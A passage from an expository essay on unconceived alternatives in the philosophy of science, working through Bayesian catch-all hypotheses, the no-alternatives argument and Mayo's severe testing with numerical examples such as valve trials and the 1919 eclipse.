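| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

In every row, the test eliminates the same two rivals and H predicts the result equally well, so only *q* determines whether H ends up fairly probable or nearly certain. Even in the worst case, where *q* is 1, passing the test raises H's probability from 0.5 to 0.71, because H and the catch-all share the 0.3 that the eliminated rivals had.

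Nobody can state *q* with confidence, because the catch-all is not a theory and makes no predictions of its own. *q* is an average of the probabilities that all the unformulated hypotheses give to the result, weighted by how probable each would be if the catch-all were true. Calculating it would require knowing what those hypotheses are. Ruhmkorff illustrates this in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* with the movement of the Earth. The hypothesis that the Earth moves and the Sun does not predicts, given suitable auxiliary assumptions, that nearby stars will seem to shift slightly during the year. The denial of that hypothesis makes no definite prediction, because there would be no shift if the Earth stood still but there would be one if the Earth and the Sun both moved.

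Even when a prediction is precise and surprising, *q* may not be very low. For example, the prediction that led to Neptune's discovery also follows from general relativity, which was then still part of the catch-all. A theory that later replaces H usually has to agree with the tests H passed, so passing them is weakest as evidence against the rivals that matter most, even if it counts heavily against the catch-all as a whole.

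### The one-half ceiling

If Stanford is right, there is probably an unconceived theory at least as plausible as the best one we have. The catch-all includes that theory, so Ruhmkorff reasons that it should be at least about as probable as the best hypothesis. In the example, keep the known rivals at 0.2 and 0.1, and give H and the catch-all 0.35 each. If *q* is 1, the pass raises H to 0.35 / 0.70, which is exactly one half. In general, if the priors of H and the catch-all are *h* and *c*,

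> P(H | E) = *h* / (*h* + *c*),

which cannot exceed one half unless *h* is greater than *c*. Further tests of the same kind don't help. Once the known rivals have gone, H can only gain at the expense of the catch-all, and a result that both make certain leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

Ruhmkorff says this limit of one half applies when there is no evidence against the catch-all, but it requires the slightly stronger condition that the evidence does not favour H over the catch-all. Suppose that H and the catch-all start at 0.35 each, and *q* is about 0.54. The pass leaves the catch-all at 0.35, so it is not evidence against the catch-all in the usual sense, but H rises to 0.65 because it gains all the probability that the known rivals lose.

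The ceiling also rises if an equally good rival is only probable. Let *p* be the probability that such a rival exists. If it does, H can have a probability of at most one half, since H and the rival cannot both be true. If it doesn't, H could in principle be certain. So the most that H can have is

> *p*/2 + (1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*/2.

This is 0.6 if *p* is 0.8, and 0.85 if *p* is 0.3. Stanford's historical cases do not establish that *p* is high, so they do not establish that every fundamental theory's probability is limited to one half.

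They also leave it unclear what prior the catch-all should have. Suppose two people agree that the priors of the known hypotheses are in the ratio 5 : 2 : 1 and that *q* is 1, but one gives the catch-all a prior of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.6. After the same pass, the first gives H a probability of 0.85 and the second 0.29.

Ruhmkorff thinks that scientists may eventually get evidence about the catch-all. If a theory survived generations of vigorous efforts to replace it, that would be a reason to think that no serious rival remained. But scientists have to decide what to believe now, and he compares them to masons who will not live to see their cathedral finished. An *evidentialist* says that they should never believe more than their present evidence supports. Ruhmkorff tentatively prefers *voluntarism*, which permits a range of probabilities for the catch-all, from fairly low to fairly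 high. One of his reasons is that some scientists would work harder on a theory they believed in than on one they expected to be replaced.

That may be a good reason for a laboratory to welcome believers, but it is not evidence that the theory is true. Ruhmkorff leaves open whether the benefits of a belief can make it rational. His stronger argument is that nobody has a reliable method for finding the catch-all's probability. If he is right, neither of the two people above has made an obvious mistake, and a passed test cannot settle their disagreement.

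### Comparing only the known hypotheses

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed in 1990 that scientists should do without the catch-all. He thought that nobody could say how probable it makes a result without predicting the future course of science. If R is a known rival, dividing Bayes' rule for H by Bayes' rule for R makes P(E) cancel out:

> P(H | E) / P(R | E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | R)].

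Everything on the right concerns a hypothesis that someone has formulated. In the worked example, H starts out two and a half times as probable as its stronger known rival, and the test eliminates that rival. A scientist who has to choose among the known hypotheses can choose H without an opinion about *q*.

Comparing the three known hypotheses does not show whether H is probably true. If we suppose that one of them is true, H's probability starts at 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625, and passing the test raises it to 1. But this certainty depends on the supposition, which the argument from unconceived alternatives calls into question.

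Wenmackers and Romeijn give an example of how misleading such certainty can be. A food inspector wants to know whether a restaurant takes the required precautions against salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection if the restaurant takes them and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. She orders five dishes, and her test strips indicate that all five are infected. The probability of five infected dishes is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen takes precautions, and 0.2⁵, or about one in three thousand, if it doesn't. If she initially thought a careful kitchen and a careless one equally likely, she should now consider the careless one more than three million times as probable. But five infected dishes would be very surprising even in a careless kitchen. She then realizes that the strips might be contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive.

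Both known hypotheses made the inspector's result very improbable, which warned her that her list was missing something. A scientist whose hypothesis H has passed a test gets no such warning, because H predicted the result.

### When someone thinks of a new hypothesis

Bayes' rule revises the probabilities of hypotheses that already have priors. The inspector had no prior for the hypothesis that the strips were contaminated, so she cannot use the rule to decide what to do with this new idea. She has also already taken the five positive results into account, so applying the rule to them again would change nothing.

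John Earman described two ways to give a new hypothesis a probability. People can take it from the catch-all's probability, a method he called "shaving off", or they can reset all their probabilities. Shaving off has the advantage of leaving the older hypotheses' probabilities unchanged, but it can give a new hypothesis too little. Suppose that in the worked example people put *q* at 0.1, so that after the pass H has a probability of 0.96 and the catch-all has 0.04. Someone then proposes a hypothesis N that predicts the result as firmly as H does. If N's probability can come only from the catch-all, it is at most 0.04, however good N is. Earman worried that shaving off would give later theories smaller and smaller probabilities. He also thought it described scientific revolutions poorly, since they can change people's whole view of what is possible.

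Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid some of this unfairness by going back to the beginning. In their *open-minded Bayesianism*, people give the new hypothesis the prior that it would have had if someone had thought of it in time, and then work out again what the old evidence shows. Suppose N gets half of the catch-all's original 0.2, and the rest of the catch-all still gives the result a probability of 0.1. Then

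> P(H | E) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.82,

and N gets 0.16. H has fallen from 0.96 to 0.82 although nobody has made a new observation.

The calculation also shows that the original estimate of *q* was much too low. With *q* at 0.1, the whole catch-all contributed 0.02 to the probability of the result. N alone contributes 0.1, so *q* should have been at least 0.5. People could not have known this before they thought of N.

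Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the catch-all's prior and predictions unspecified, whereas this example puts numbers on them. They report only how the known hypotheses compare, so they would say that H is five times as probable as N. If the inspector gives her three hypotheses equal priors, contaminated strips come out 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Critics may complain that she still has no unconditional opinion about the restaurant. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this in order to leave room for new theories. Under their method, as under Salmon's, people decide what to believe on the temporary supposition that the truth is among the hypotheses they have.

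Using old evidence in this way can prevent convergence on the truth. A standard Bayesian with a suitable list of hypotheses that includes the true one will, with probability 1, converge on the truth as data accumulate. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, prove that open-minded Bayesians have no such guarantee, even after someone has added the true hypothesis to the list. Convergence can fail if people endlessly add false hypotheses designed to fit the data already collected, because each new hypothesis gets credit for "predicting" results that its inventor already knew.

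Their remedy limits a new hypothesis's prior and treats the hypothesis as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the person's own earlier probabilities did, so only later results can favour it. This seems sensible for a hypothesis built around the data, but too strict for the inspector, whose five positive results would no longer support the idea that her strips are contaminated. Contamination is an ordinary possibility that she had overlooked, and she did not have to adjust it to fit what she saw.

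When a new hypothesis is added, open-minded Bayesianism keeps the ratios between the older hypotheses' probabilities the same. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have defended a similar principle called *reverse Bayesianism*. It extends a familiar Bayesian maxim, which the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, summarise roughly as holding fixed any degrees of belief that learning does not directly affect. But it can be unclear which ratios to preserve.

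Suppose a physicist in 1838 thinks light is equally likely to be projectiles or vibrations of the ether. As far as she knows, "light is a wave" and "light is a vibration of the ether" are the same hypothesis. She then thinks of electromagnetic waves and gives them a probability of 1/5. She can no longer consider both hypotheses exactly as likely as projectiles. If she keeps ether vibrations and projectiles equally likely, at 2/5 each, waves in general become more likely than projectiles, by three to two. If she keeps waves in general and projectiles equally likely, ether vibrations become less likely than projectiles.

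Steele and Stefánsson reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule and defend a restricted version. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to counterexamples by Anna Mahtani by dividing the change into two stages. The physicist would first work out how her old possibilities fit into the enlarged set, then assign probabilities. Schipper (2025) shows that someone with even slight doubt about their original prior can depart from reverse Bayesianism, because a new idea may prompt them to abandon that prior. So Earman's second option, resetting everything, is sometimes reasonable, and the probability H had after passing its test may then offer little guidance.

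Nobody can predict which new hypothesis they will think of, since predicting it would mean already having thought of it. But Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, point out that people seem to learn when they are likely to have overlooked something. A conservationist who has seen one imported insect become a pest can expect unpleasant surprises from the next one without knowing what they will be. If experience can make people more worried about unknown possibilities, perhaps it can also make them less worried, for instance when a long search has found nothing.

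### The no-alternatives argument

Scientists sometimes trust a theory partly because nobody has found another that does the same job. This is an important argument for string theory, a proposed account of all the fundamental forces. Its characteristic predictions are far beyond what present experiments can test. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove that, under certain assumptions, a failure to find alternatives raises the probability of the theory.

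They ask whether H is *empirically adequate*, meaning consistent with all past and future observations. Let T be the claim that it is, and let F be the fact that scientists have looked hard for an alternative without finding one. An alternative has to satisfy the same theoretical constraints as H, fit the existing data and make distinguishable predictions about some future experiments. Nobody knows how many such alternatives exist or how hard they are to find. "Difficulty" here includes the limits of the scientists' abilities and resources. The theorem has five assumptions:

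1. If we already knew how many alternatives exist, the failure to find one would have no further bearing on whether H is empirically adequate.
2. The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. At a given difficulty, having more alternatives never makes failure more likely. With a given number of alternatives, greater difficulty never makes failure less likely.
4. Having more alternatives never makes it more likely that H is empirically adequate.
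5. We are unsure of the number of alternatives. For at least two of the numbers we consider possible, the smaller one makes both failure and the empirical adequacy of H strictly more likely.

It follows that P(T | F) > P(T). The proof compares the possible numbers of alternatives in pairs. For each pair, it calculates how much more likely failure is under the smaller number than under the larger, and how much more likely H is to be adequate, then multiplies the two differences. Assumptions 3 and 4 ensure that none of these products is negative, and assumption 5 ensures that at least one is positive. With small adjustments, the theorem also covers the possibility of infinitely many alternatives, unless someone is certain that there are infinitely many.

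The theorem shows that the probability goes up, but not by how much. Suppose there are either no alternatives or five, with equal probability, and H is empirically adequate with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. The prior probability of T, the claim that H is empirically adequate, is then 0.6. If the search would miss all five alternatives half the time, finding none raises the probability of T to 0.7. If it would miss them all 95 percent of the time, finding none raises it only to about 0.61.

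The conclusion is also about empirical adequacy, not truth. Dawid and colleagues count theories as the same if they make exactly the same predictions, since otherwise it would be easy to construct infinitely many alternatives. They also ignore differences of detail, such as the exact value of a parameter. Their example is the Higgs mechanism, which physicists use to explain how certain particles have mass. From the 1980s physicists were confident that nothing else could account for the data, and they expected the Large Hadron Collider to find evidence of the mechanism. But they had no particular confidence in any one detailed version of it. The argument supported a general principle, much as Chakravartty's realist would believe only part of a theory.

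Van Basshuysen (2015) objects that the proof begs the question, because it can convince only people who already think that something other than empirical evidence can confirm a theory. The objection has some merit, since assumption 5 already links the success of the search to the adequacy of H. But that link is hard to deny for anyone who admits being unsure how many alternatives there are. A more serious worry is that the confirmation may be tiny.

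### Other reasons why a search might fail

A search for alternatives may fail because the problem is hard. In the example with five possible alternatives, suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. Scientists would miss the alternatives 10 percent of the time if the problem is easy and 90 percent of the time if it is hard, so on average they would still miss them half the time. The failure raises the probability that H is empirically adequate from 0.6 to 0.7, but it also raises the probability that the problem is hard from 0.5 to 0.63, a proportionally larger increase. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that this can weaken the argument. To use it with confidence, scientists would have to show that the failure supports H more than it supports the claim that the problem is too difficult for them, which is hard to show in general.

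Assumption 2, that difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives, looks doubtful, but *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general theorem that does not need it. The objection from difficulty still applies because it concerns the size of the effect.

Scientists may also have failed to find alternatives to a theory because they were not diligent or clever enough. Dawid considers this in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017). He says that someone who already suspected this, and thought it very unlikely that there were few alternatives, will mostly become more convinced of their suspicion and will see the failed search as only slight support for the theory.

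His answer is to look at the research programme's record. If other theories in it also seemed to have no alternatives and then made successful predictions, that suggests that scientists in the field do not usually miss many alternatives. The success of the Higgs mechanism is such evidence for particle physics. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) agrees that unconceived alternatives are the obvious weakness of the no-alternatives argument, which needs support from other arguments. But a fair record must also include failures, such as Arago's list of two theories of light, which would have looked complete to many physicists in 1838. Someone assessing string theory also has to decide which earlier theories resemble it closely enough to count, although none of them was so far from experimental test.

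Conservatism can also affect what scientists count as an alternative. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) argues that "no alternative has been found" usually means that nobody has found one that is equally developed and meets all the same requirements. A theory that thousands of people have worked on for decades will be better developed than one that a few people have worked on in their spare time. If a field funds only the first, the second will not count as an alternative, and the field will cite the lack of alternatives as a reason to keep funding the first. A failed search of this kind is weak evidence about what a fairer search would have found.

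### When the absence of rivals is evidence

In *Realism and the absence of rivals*, Dellsén (2016) approaches the same question through the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Someone who has never seen a pink elephant has some evidence that none exist. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely it was beforehand that none existed, and on how likely the person would have been to come across one if they did exist.

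Dellsén applies this to serious rivals that the evidence supports equally well. Take some group of theories, and let *a* be the proportion that have no such rival. Let *s*, which he calls *sensitivity*, be the proportion of the remaining theories for which scientists have found a rival. Scientists cannot find a rival that doesn't exist, so among the theories for which they have found none, the proportion that really have none is

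> *a* / [*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*)].

In Dellsén's example, *a* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.9. Out of 100 theories, 20 have no equally good rival, and scientists have found rivals to 72 of the other 80. That leaves 28 theories with no known rival, of which 20, or about 71 percent, really have none. So even if most theories have equally good rivals, most of those that survive a sensitive search may have none. For a theory with no known rival, the ceiling on the probability of H rises from 0.5 to about 0.86. If sensitivity were only 0.5, however, scientists would have missed rivals to 40 theories, and only a third of the theories with no known rival would really have none.

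Dellsén suggests four signs of high sensitivity: the subject is not too alien to ordinary ways of thinking, scientists are willing to consider new approaches, the community is large and well trained, and the theory has been around for a long time. He argues that the photon theory of light and modern genetics do much better on community size and the age of the theory than the ether theory and the nineteenth-century theories of heredity did, and no worse on the other two signs. Einstein proposed the photon theory in 1905, whereas Fresnel's ether theory was less than forty years old when Maxwell put forward a rival model in 1855. This weakens Stanford's inference from the old theories to the new ones.

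This is a good reply to Stanford, but it only compares past and present. Dellsén does not claim to know how sensitive any search has been, and without a value for *s* the formula cannot show that a theory probably has no rivals. Newton's mechanics also had a large community and more than two centuries of acceptance, yet it had an unconceived rival. Dellsén treats it as a rare exception, which is fair, since even a highly sensitive search can miss a rival. But few theories have been so widely accepted for so long, so there are few cases from which to judge how rare such exceptions are.

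The effect of a larger community also depends on how differently its members think. Suppose that ten research groups look for a rival, and each has a 20 percent chance of finding one if it exists. If their chances are independent, at least one group will succeed with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. If they have the same training and would overlook the same things, the probability stays at 0.2. With *a* at 0.2, failure by the independent groups makes it about 70 percent likely that the theory has no equally good rival, while failure by the similar groups makes it only 24 percent likely. Dellsén cites a survey in which around 90 percent of scientists agreed that they should consider new ideas even if these contradict their own work. The survey is better evidence of what scientists value than of what they do when they review a grant application. Stanford's complaint about conservatism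 is therefore a reason to expect less from the growth of science than the number of scientists suggests.

A failed search can nevertheless do what a passed test often cannot, and count against the catch-all. Ruhmkorff says that it is hard to see how anyone could get evidence against a theory that nobody has articulated. But suppose that in the worked example *q* is 1, so that the pass leaves H at 0.71. Scientists then carry out a search that would find the true theory with probability *s* if it were in the catch-all, and assume for simplicity that the search would find nothing if H were true. When it finds nothing, the probability of H becomes

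> 0.5 / [0.5 + 0.2(1 − *s*)],

which is 0.83 if *s* is 0.5 and 0.96 if *s* is 0.9. Even if H and the catch-all had started at 0.35 each, a search with *s* at 0.9 would take H from one half to 0.91.

The formula is the same as the one for the test, with 1 − *s* in place of *q*. Like *q*, *s* is hard to estimate. But *q* depends on what unknown theories would predict, whereas *s* depends partly on facts about the searchers that people can investigate, such as how many groups looked, whether they started from different assumptions, and whether anyone would have paid them to develop a rival if they had found one.

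## Severe tests and the rivals they do not rule out

Bayes' rule makes the value of a passed test depend on the catch-all's prior and on *q*, and nobody knows either number. Some philosophers prefer not to give hypotheses probabilities and instead ask how hard the test was to pass.

Karl Popper made famous the idea that an observation supports a theory only if it comes from a severe test, meaning a serious attempt to refute the theory. The philosopher Deborah Mayo agrees, but complains in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny* (2006) that Popper never adequately explained what makes a test severe. Popper's formal conditions were that the hypothesis entails the result, or at least fits it, and that existing rival hypotheses do not predict the result. The wave theory of light met both conditions when it passed Foucault's test, but Maxwell's theory, which nobody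 had yet proposed, would have passed it too.

Popper knew that this could happen, so he required that the result come from sincere efforts to overthrow the hypothesis, though he admitted that sincerity could not be formalized. Mayo thinks sincere effort is not enough, because an honest experimenter may use a test that could not have found the error. Popper's follower Alan Musgrave says it is reasonable to believe whichever hypothesis has best withstood serious criticism. Mayo points out that the first hypothesis anyone proposes can meet this standard after hardly any testing. She found what she thought Popper's account lacked in statistical methods, which he once told her he regretted never having had the chance to learn.

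### Well tested and probable

Statisticians calculate *error probabilities*, which measure how often a procedure would mislead the people using it. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, built a general account of evidence on them. In her recent article *Severe Testing* she says that data support a hypothesis H only if

1. H agrees with the data, and
2. with high probability, H would not have passed the test so well if H were false.

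The probability in the second condition is the severity with which H has passed:

> severity = P(a result that agrees less well with H; H is false).

The semicolon means "calculated on the supposition that". We can suppose that H is false without saying how probable that is, so the calculation needs no prior. If H could be false in several ways, the probability has to be high for each of them, so the test's severity depends on the alternative it is worst at detecting.

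Mayo gives the example of a student called Isaac, who takes an exam to show that he is ready for college. His score is good evidence that he is ready if students who have not mastered the material almost never score as high, but poor evidence if most of them would. A harder exam does not give better evidence for every conclusion, because if nearly everyone fails, failing is poor evidence that a student is not ready. Severity therefore depends on the conclusion and the result as well as on the exam.

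A hypothesis can be probable without being well tested. Suppose that Isaac comes from a suburb where 95 percent of students are ready, and that 90 percent of ready students pass an easy exam, as do 80 percent of unready ones. When Isaac passes, Bayes' rule raises the probability that he is ready from 0.95 to about 0.955. But the severity of the test is only 0.2, because an unready student has only a 20 percent chance of failing, and almost all of our confidence comes from the rate of readiness in his suburb.

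### Three hundred trials without a failure

Suppose an engineer operates a new type of valve 300 times and it never fails. Assume that every trial has the same chance of failure and that the trials are independent. If the failure rate were exactly 1 percent, the probability of no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, and a higher rate would make it smaller still. So if the rate were 1 percent or more, at least one failure would have occurred with a probability of at least

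> 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The claim that the rate is under 1 percent therefore passes with a severity of about 0.95. The same trials test other claims more or less severely:

| Claim about the failure rate | Severity |
|---|---|
| Under 2 percent | 0.998 |
| Under 1 percent | 0.95 |
| Under 0.5 percent | 0.78 |
| Under 0.1 percent | 0.26 |
| Exactly zero | 0 |

The test does not support the last claim because a valve that failed once in a billion times would almost certainly have passed all 300 trials. The engineer would need about 3,000 trials to test "under 0.1 percent" as severely as "under 1 percent". Mayo wants people to report the claims their data warrant and at least one claim the data do not warrant, and a table like this makes that easy.

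A severity of 0.95 does not make it 95 percent probable that the rate is under 1 percent. Suppose that 19 out of 20 new designs fail 1 percent of the time and the other one never fails. After 300 trials without a failure, Bayes' rule makes it only about 52 percent probable that the tested design is the one that never fails. Mayo would reject this calculation because she denies that the proportion of true hypotheses in a collection is the probability that a particular one is true, even if it is picked at random. But severity measures only how good the test was, and a buyer deciding whether to install the valve would be foolish to ignore how often new designs turn out badly.

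However, the engineer did not have to list the ways in which a valve can fail. A failure rate of 1 percent or more could come from a cracked seal, a weak spring or a fault that nobody has thought of. The test would probably have revealed any fault that caused failures at that rate. It has therefore ruled out many unconceived possibilities at once, without anyone having to guess *q*.

This depends on the two assumptions and on the trials representing the conditions of use. Independence can fail if, for example, one valve in 100 has a defect that makes it fail every time and the others never fail. If the engineer tries 300 different valves once each, she will still find a defective one with probability 0.95, as before. The probability falls to 0.26 if she tries 30 valves ten times each, and to 0.01 if she tries one valve 300 times.

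Now suppose the valves are all alike but jam below freezing, and the engineer ran all her trials at room temperature. She was certain to see no failures. If the valve spends 2 percent of its working life below freezing, its failure rate in use is 2 percent, and her 300 trials are no evidence against this. They severely tested only a claim about valves at room temperature. Had she drawn her trials at random from the conditions of use, she would have seen at least one failure with probability 0.998, even if she had never suspected the cold. But to do that she would need to know where people will use the valve, and she cannot sample next year's conditions.

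*Sensitivity and Severity* (Mayo, 2023) calls the checking of such assumptions *auditing* and treats it as a crucial part of the severity requirement. If nobody can estimate the error probabilities even roughly, the severity counts as low.

### Rivals that predict the same result

Severity seems much harder to achieve when H is a scientific theory. If a rival predicts the same result as H, H would have passed the test even if the rival were true and H false, so the test's severity against that rival is close to zero. Since people can always construct a rival that fits the result, perhaps no test is severe.

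Some of these rivals are easy to dismiss. Suppose four tosses of a coin give heads, tails, tails, heads. The hypothesis that the coin was bound to land in exactly that order fits this result perfectly, and better than the hypothesis that the coin is fair. But someone who makes up the hypothesis after seeing the tosses would have got a perfect fit whatever the result, so the hypothesis has passed with a severity of zero.

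Iseda, in *Does severe testing overcome underdetermination?*, points out that one could write such hypotheses down beforehand, one for each of the 16 possible sequences. If the coin is fair, each hypothesis has a 15 in 16 chance of failing, so the one that passes has passed a fairly severe test against the rival hypothesis that the coin is fair, with a severity of 15/16. But the test is hardly severe against the rival hypothesis that the coin produces that same sequence nine times out of ten.

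Iseda's other point is more troublesome. If a test has to be severe against every rival, that includes these 16 hypotheses, and some of them predict results that also fit the hypothesis the experimenter cares about. Almost no hypothesis would then pass severely. Iseda thinks Mayo should allow prior probabilities so that she can give the absurd hypotheses very low ones. Uchii, in *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity*, argues that anyone applying the requirement must know all the alternative hypotheses in advance, which is impossible if some of them are unconceived.

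Mayo has two replies. In *Can Scientific Theories Be Warranted with Severity?* she describes a "rigged" rival as one defined to fit any evidence that people count as H passing a test. Whatever the engineer does, someone can say that the valve is faulty and that something hides the fault during every test. But anyone who accepted such objections would never accept any hypothesis, even a true one. Mayo judges a method by the mistakes it leads to, and a method that always rejects true hypotheses is as bad as a method can be.

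Mayo also replies that a test supports only the part of a theory that it probed. She uses "H is false" to mean that H is wrong about the particular matter under test, not that something in the catch-all is true. It is often possible to cover all the alternatives on that matter, as when the failure rate is either under 1 percent or not. Foucault's experiment was a severe test of the claim that light is slower in water, which survived Maxwell's theory and the photon. It was not a severe test of the claim that light is a vibration of the ether, which did not survive them. Mayo counts this stability as an advantage, because a new theory that agrees about a tested detail does not change how well that detail has been tested.

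### The eclipse of 1919

According to general relativity, light that passes the edge of the Sun should bend by 1.75 arc-seconds (an arc-second is 1/3600 of a degree). Newton's theory of gravity suggests about half as much, 0.87 arc-seconds. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars that appeared near the Sun during an eclipse, and compared their positions with those in photographs taken a few months before or after it.

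Mayo treats this as a test of whether the deflection was greater than 0.87. Scientists first had to establish whether there was an effect and how large it was, then whether the Sun's gravity caused it. Defenders of Newton suggested other causes. Many of these fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did, and scientists had to refute each of them separately. Radio astronomers made the first precise estimate of the deflection in the 1960s, using quasars, which are very distant sources of radio waves.

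Several other theories implied the same law of gravity as Einstein's, so even a perfect measurement would not have singled his out. Mayo accepts this and says that the eclipse test did not pass the whole of general relativity with severity.

In *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, Roberts distinguishes six claims that the photographs might support. Stronger claims require more assumptions, and each claim in this table also requires the assumptions in the rows above it.

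| Claim | Further assumption |
|---|---|
| The stars' apparent positions differed by about the predicted amount | The plates were reliable and the measurement errors random |
| Light passing the Sun's edge during the eclipse bent by about 1.75 arc-seconds | Nothing else on the way bent the light in one set of photographs but not the other |
| It bends by that amount at any time | Nothing unusual at the Sun affected the result |
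| The Sun's gravity bends it by that amount | Other causes, such as gases around the Sun, had a negligible effect |
| All gravitational fields bend light as Einstein's theory implies | The same holds throughout space and time |
| General relativity is true | No other theory accounts for all this |

Roberts thinks even the second claim is hard to defend. A cloud that acted as a lens could have been anywhere between the stars and the Earth, and might have worked by a mechanism nobody has thought of. A test of the assumption would be severe only if it had a good chance of detecting any such cloud.

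This seems too pessimistic. Later observers used other sources at other times, so unknown clouds would have had to be in the right places and bend the light by the right amount each time. Mayo's own rule is that repeating a measurement helps if whatever might spoil one result would not also spoil the others. For example, weighing a man on several scales guards against a faulty scale but does not explain why he has not gained weight. Similarly, the radio measurements make an accidental lens very unlikely but leave open which theory of gravity is true.

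### A framework that covers unknown theories

Physicists later devised a way to test many theories of gravity together. The *parametrized post-Newtonian framework* covers the *metric theories*, a large family, including general relativity, in which gravity is a feature of the geometry of space and time. Ten numbers describe how each theory behaves in weak gravitational fields, so each theory corresponds to a point in a ten-dimensional space. Experimenters measure these numbers and rule out more and more of the space without assuming that any particular metric theory is true. Mayo says the purpose was to avoid accepting general relativity too early.

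The framework does for theories of gravity what the failure rate did for faults in the valve. A measurement that rules out some values of the ten numbers counts against every metric theory with those values, including theories nobody has formulated. The framework is one of the best answers so far to the problem of unconceived alternatives.

But Roberts points out that the ten numbers mean something only if some metric theory is true, which requires the *equivalence principle*. Part of this principle is that the path of a falling body does not depend on what the body is made of. Experiments have found no difference in how certain materials fall, to better than one part in a trillion. However, physicists have tested only some kinds of matter, in one part of the universe. The principle might fail for a rare type of particle, or in places where some unknown field is stronger.

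Roberts says that a typical physicist would be impatient with these suggestions and ignore them until there was some evidence for them. A Bayesian can defend this attitude by giving the suggestions low priors, but Mayo cannot, because she does not assign priors to hypotheses. This spares her from guessing the probability of the catch-all, but it also leaves her without a simple way to say that some rivals are too far-fetched to matter.

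### Does severity leave science with too little?

The philosopher Alan Chalmers admires much of Mayo's work on experiments but thinks her standard is too strict. He argues in *The Life of Theory in the New Experimentalism* (2010) that a theory can pass a test and still be false, either because it is right about that experiment and wrong elsewhere or because another theory predicts the same result. This applies to modest experimental laws as well as to Newton's theory, since the laws also cover cases that nobody has observed. Severe testing would therefore leave us with "only some very low-level, and extremely qualified, statements".

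Chalmers thinks scientists accept whole theories on weaker grounds. It would be a strange coincidence for a false theory to fit many otherwise unconnected phenomena when nobody had adjusted it to fit them. He adds that scientists have to accept a theory beyond the area where they have tested it severely, or they could never develop it far enough to discover its limits.

Mayo denies that experimental laws are in trouble. Researchers who have run good studies of how high doses of radiation affect blood vessels can infer that the same exposure would harm other people, because they can check that the conditions are similar. If we could only ever learn about the people in a study, control groups and random assignment would be pointless. As for coincidence, if a theory would have been very unlikely to pass all its tests while false, it has passed severely. Otherwise, the coincidence is less impressive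 than Chalmers supposes.

She also argues that scientists can use a theory without accepting it. In the 1970s physicists studied a pulsar, a dense star that emits regular pulses, in orbit around a companion. They worked out what several theories of gravity implied about its orbit. Nathan Rosen's theory implied that the orbit would slow down, but it was speeding up, which refuted the theory. General relativity agreed with the observations, and the Brans–Dicke theory could be made to agree by adjusting a parameter. The physicists could not consistently have accepted all three theories while working out their implications.

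Mayo's argument is stronger than Chalmers's. When Einstein's theory replaced Newton's, physicists kept Newton's only where the difference was too small to matter, so the tests had never justified accepting all of Newton's theory. She sees signs in Chalmers's 2009 book that he was moving towards her view. But she grants Chalmers that people may not know at the time which parts of a theory their tests have warranted. Stanford made the same complaint about realists who believe only part of a theory. After Foucault's experiment, for example, many physicists would have said that it had severely tested the wave theory, because Arago had designed it to test that theory.

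Roberts argues that, on Mayo's definition, none of the tests that Newton's theory of gravity passed was even slightly severe for the theory as a whole. This is because general relativity agrees with the results of all those tests, to within the accuracy of the time, and it makes no difference that nobody had thought of it yet.

Roberts also gives a general recipe for constructing a rival to any theory whose laws apply everywhere. The rival adds a field that is too weak to notice in the region of space and time where people have tested the theory, but that makes things behave very differently elsewhere. Such a rival is not empirically equivalent to the original theory, and Roberts thinks it could resemble an ordinary physical theory.

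Mayo accepts much of this. She says that only limited aspects of theories are severely warranted at any stage, though she thinks a local result can sometimes settle a much larger question. The physicist Clifford Will conjectured that pulsars in orbit would provide the ultimate test of relativity for a wide class of metric theories, because a certain kind of gravitational wave might be possible only if general relativity were true. But the comparison is only with other metric theories, so a decisive result would still depend on the equivalence principle.

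Roberts proposes that scientists state how severe a test was *relative to* their background assumptions. To stop people from choosing whatever assumptions suit them, he would be impressed only by assumptions that let scientists measure the same quantity in several independent ways. The measurements might then disagree and expose a mistake. The equivalence principle qualifies, since physicists have measured the bending of light in several ways and the results have agreed so far.

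This is a sensible way to report a test, and the valve calculation already had this form, since the severity was 0.95 only if the trials were independent and representative. But it means we cannot judge from the severity alone whether to trust the assumptions.

### Is an unconceived rival a rigged one?

General relativity was a serious unconceived rival to Newton's theory in 1846, but it was not rigged, because it was not defined to agree with Newton's theory on every test that theory might pass in future. It would have failed if Mercury had moved as Newton's theory predicted. The rivals that Roberts describes are more contrived, since he designs them to match every test result so far, but they too could fail a test in a new region.

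However, the bare complaint that *some* unconceived rival might be true is rigged, because anyone can make it about any hypothesis after any result. Mayo explicitly counts appeals to an unknown and unnamed rival as rigged. Her reply is good against people who use the complaint to reject everything.

This argument is much less effective against people who withhold belief selectively. Someone could accept that the valve rarely fails at room temperature, that light is slower in water and that the Sun bends starlight, but withhold belief from theories about what light and gravity fundamentally are. They would still accept plenty of true hypotheses, though they would miss a fundamental theory that happened to be true. But Mayo would not usually say that the whole of such a theory had passed a severe test either. On fundamental theories, her view is therefore closer to Stanford's than her impatience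 with rigged rivals suggests.

### Which rivals does a test have to exclude?

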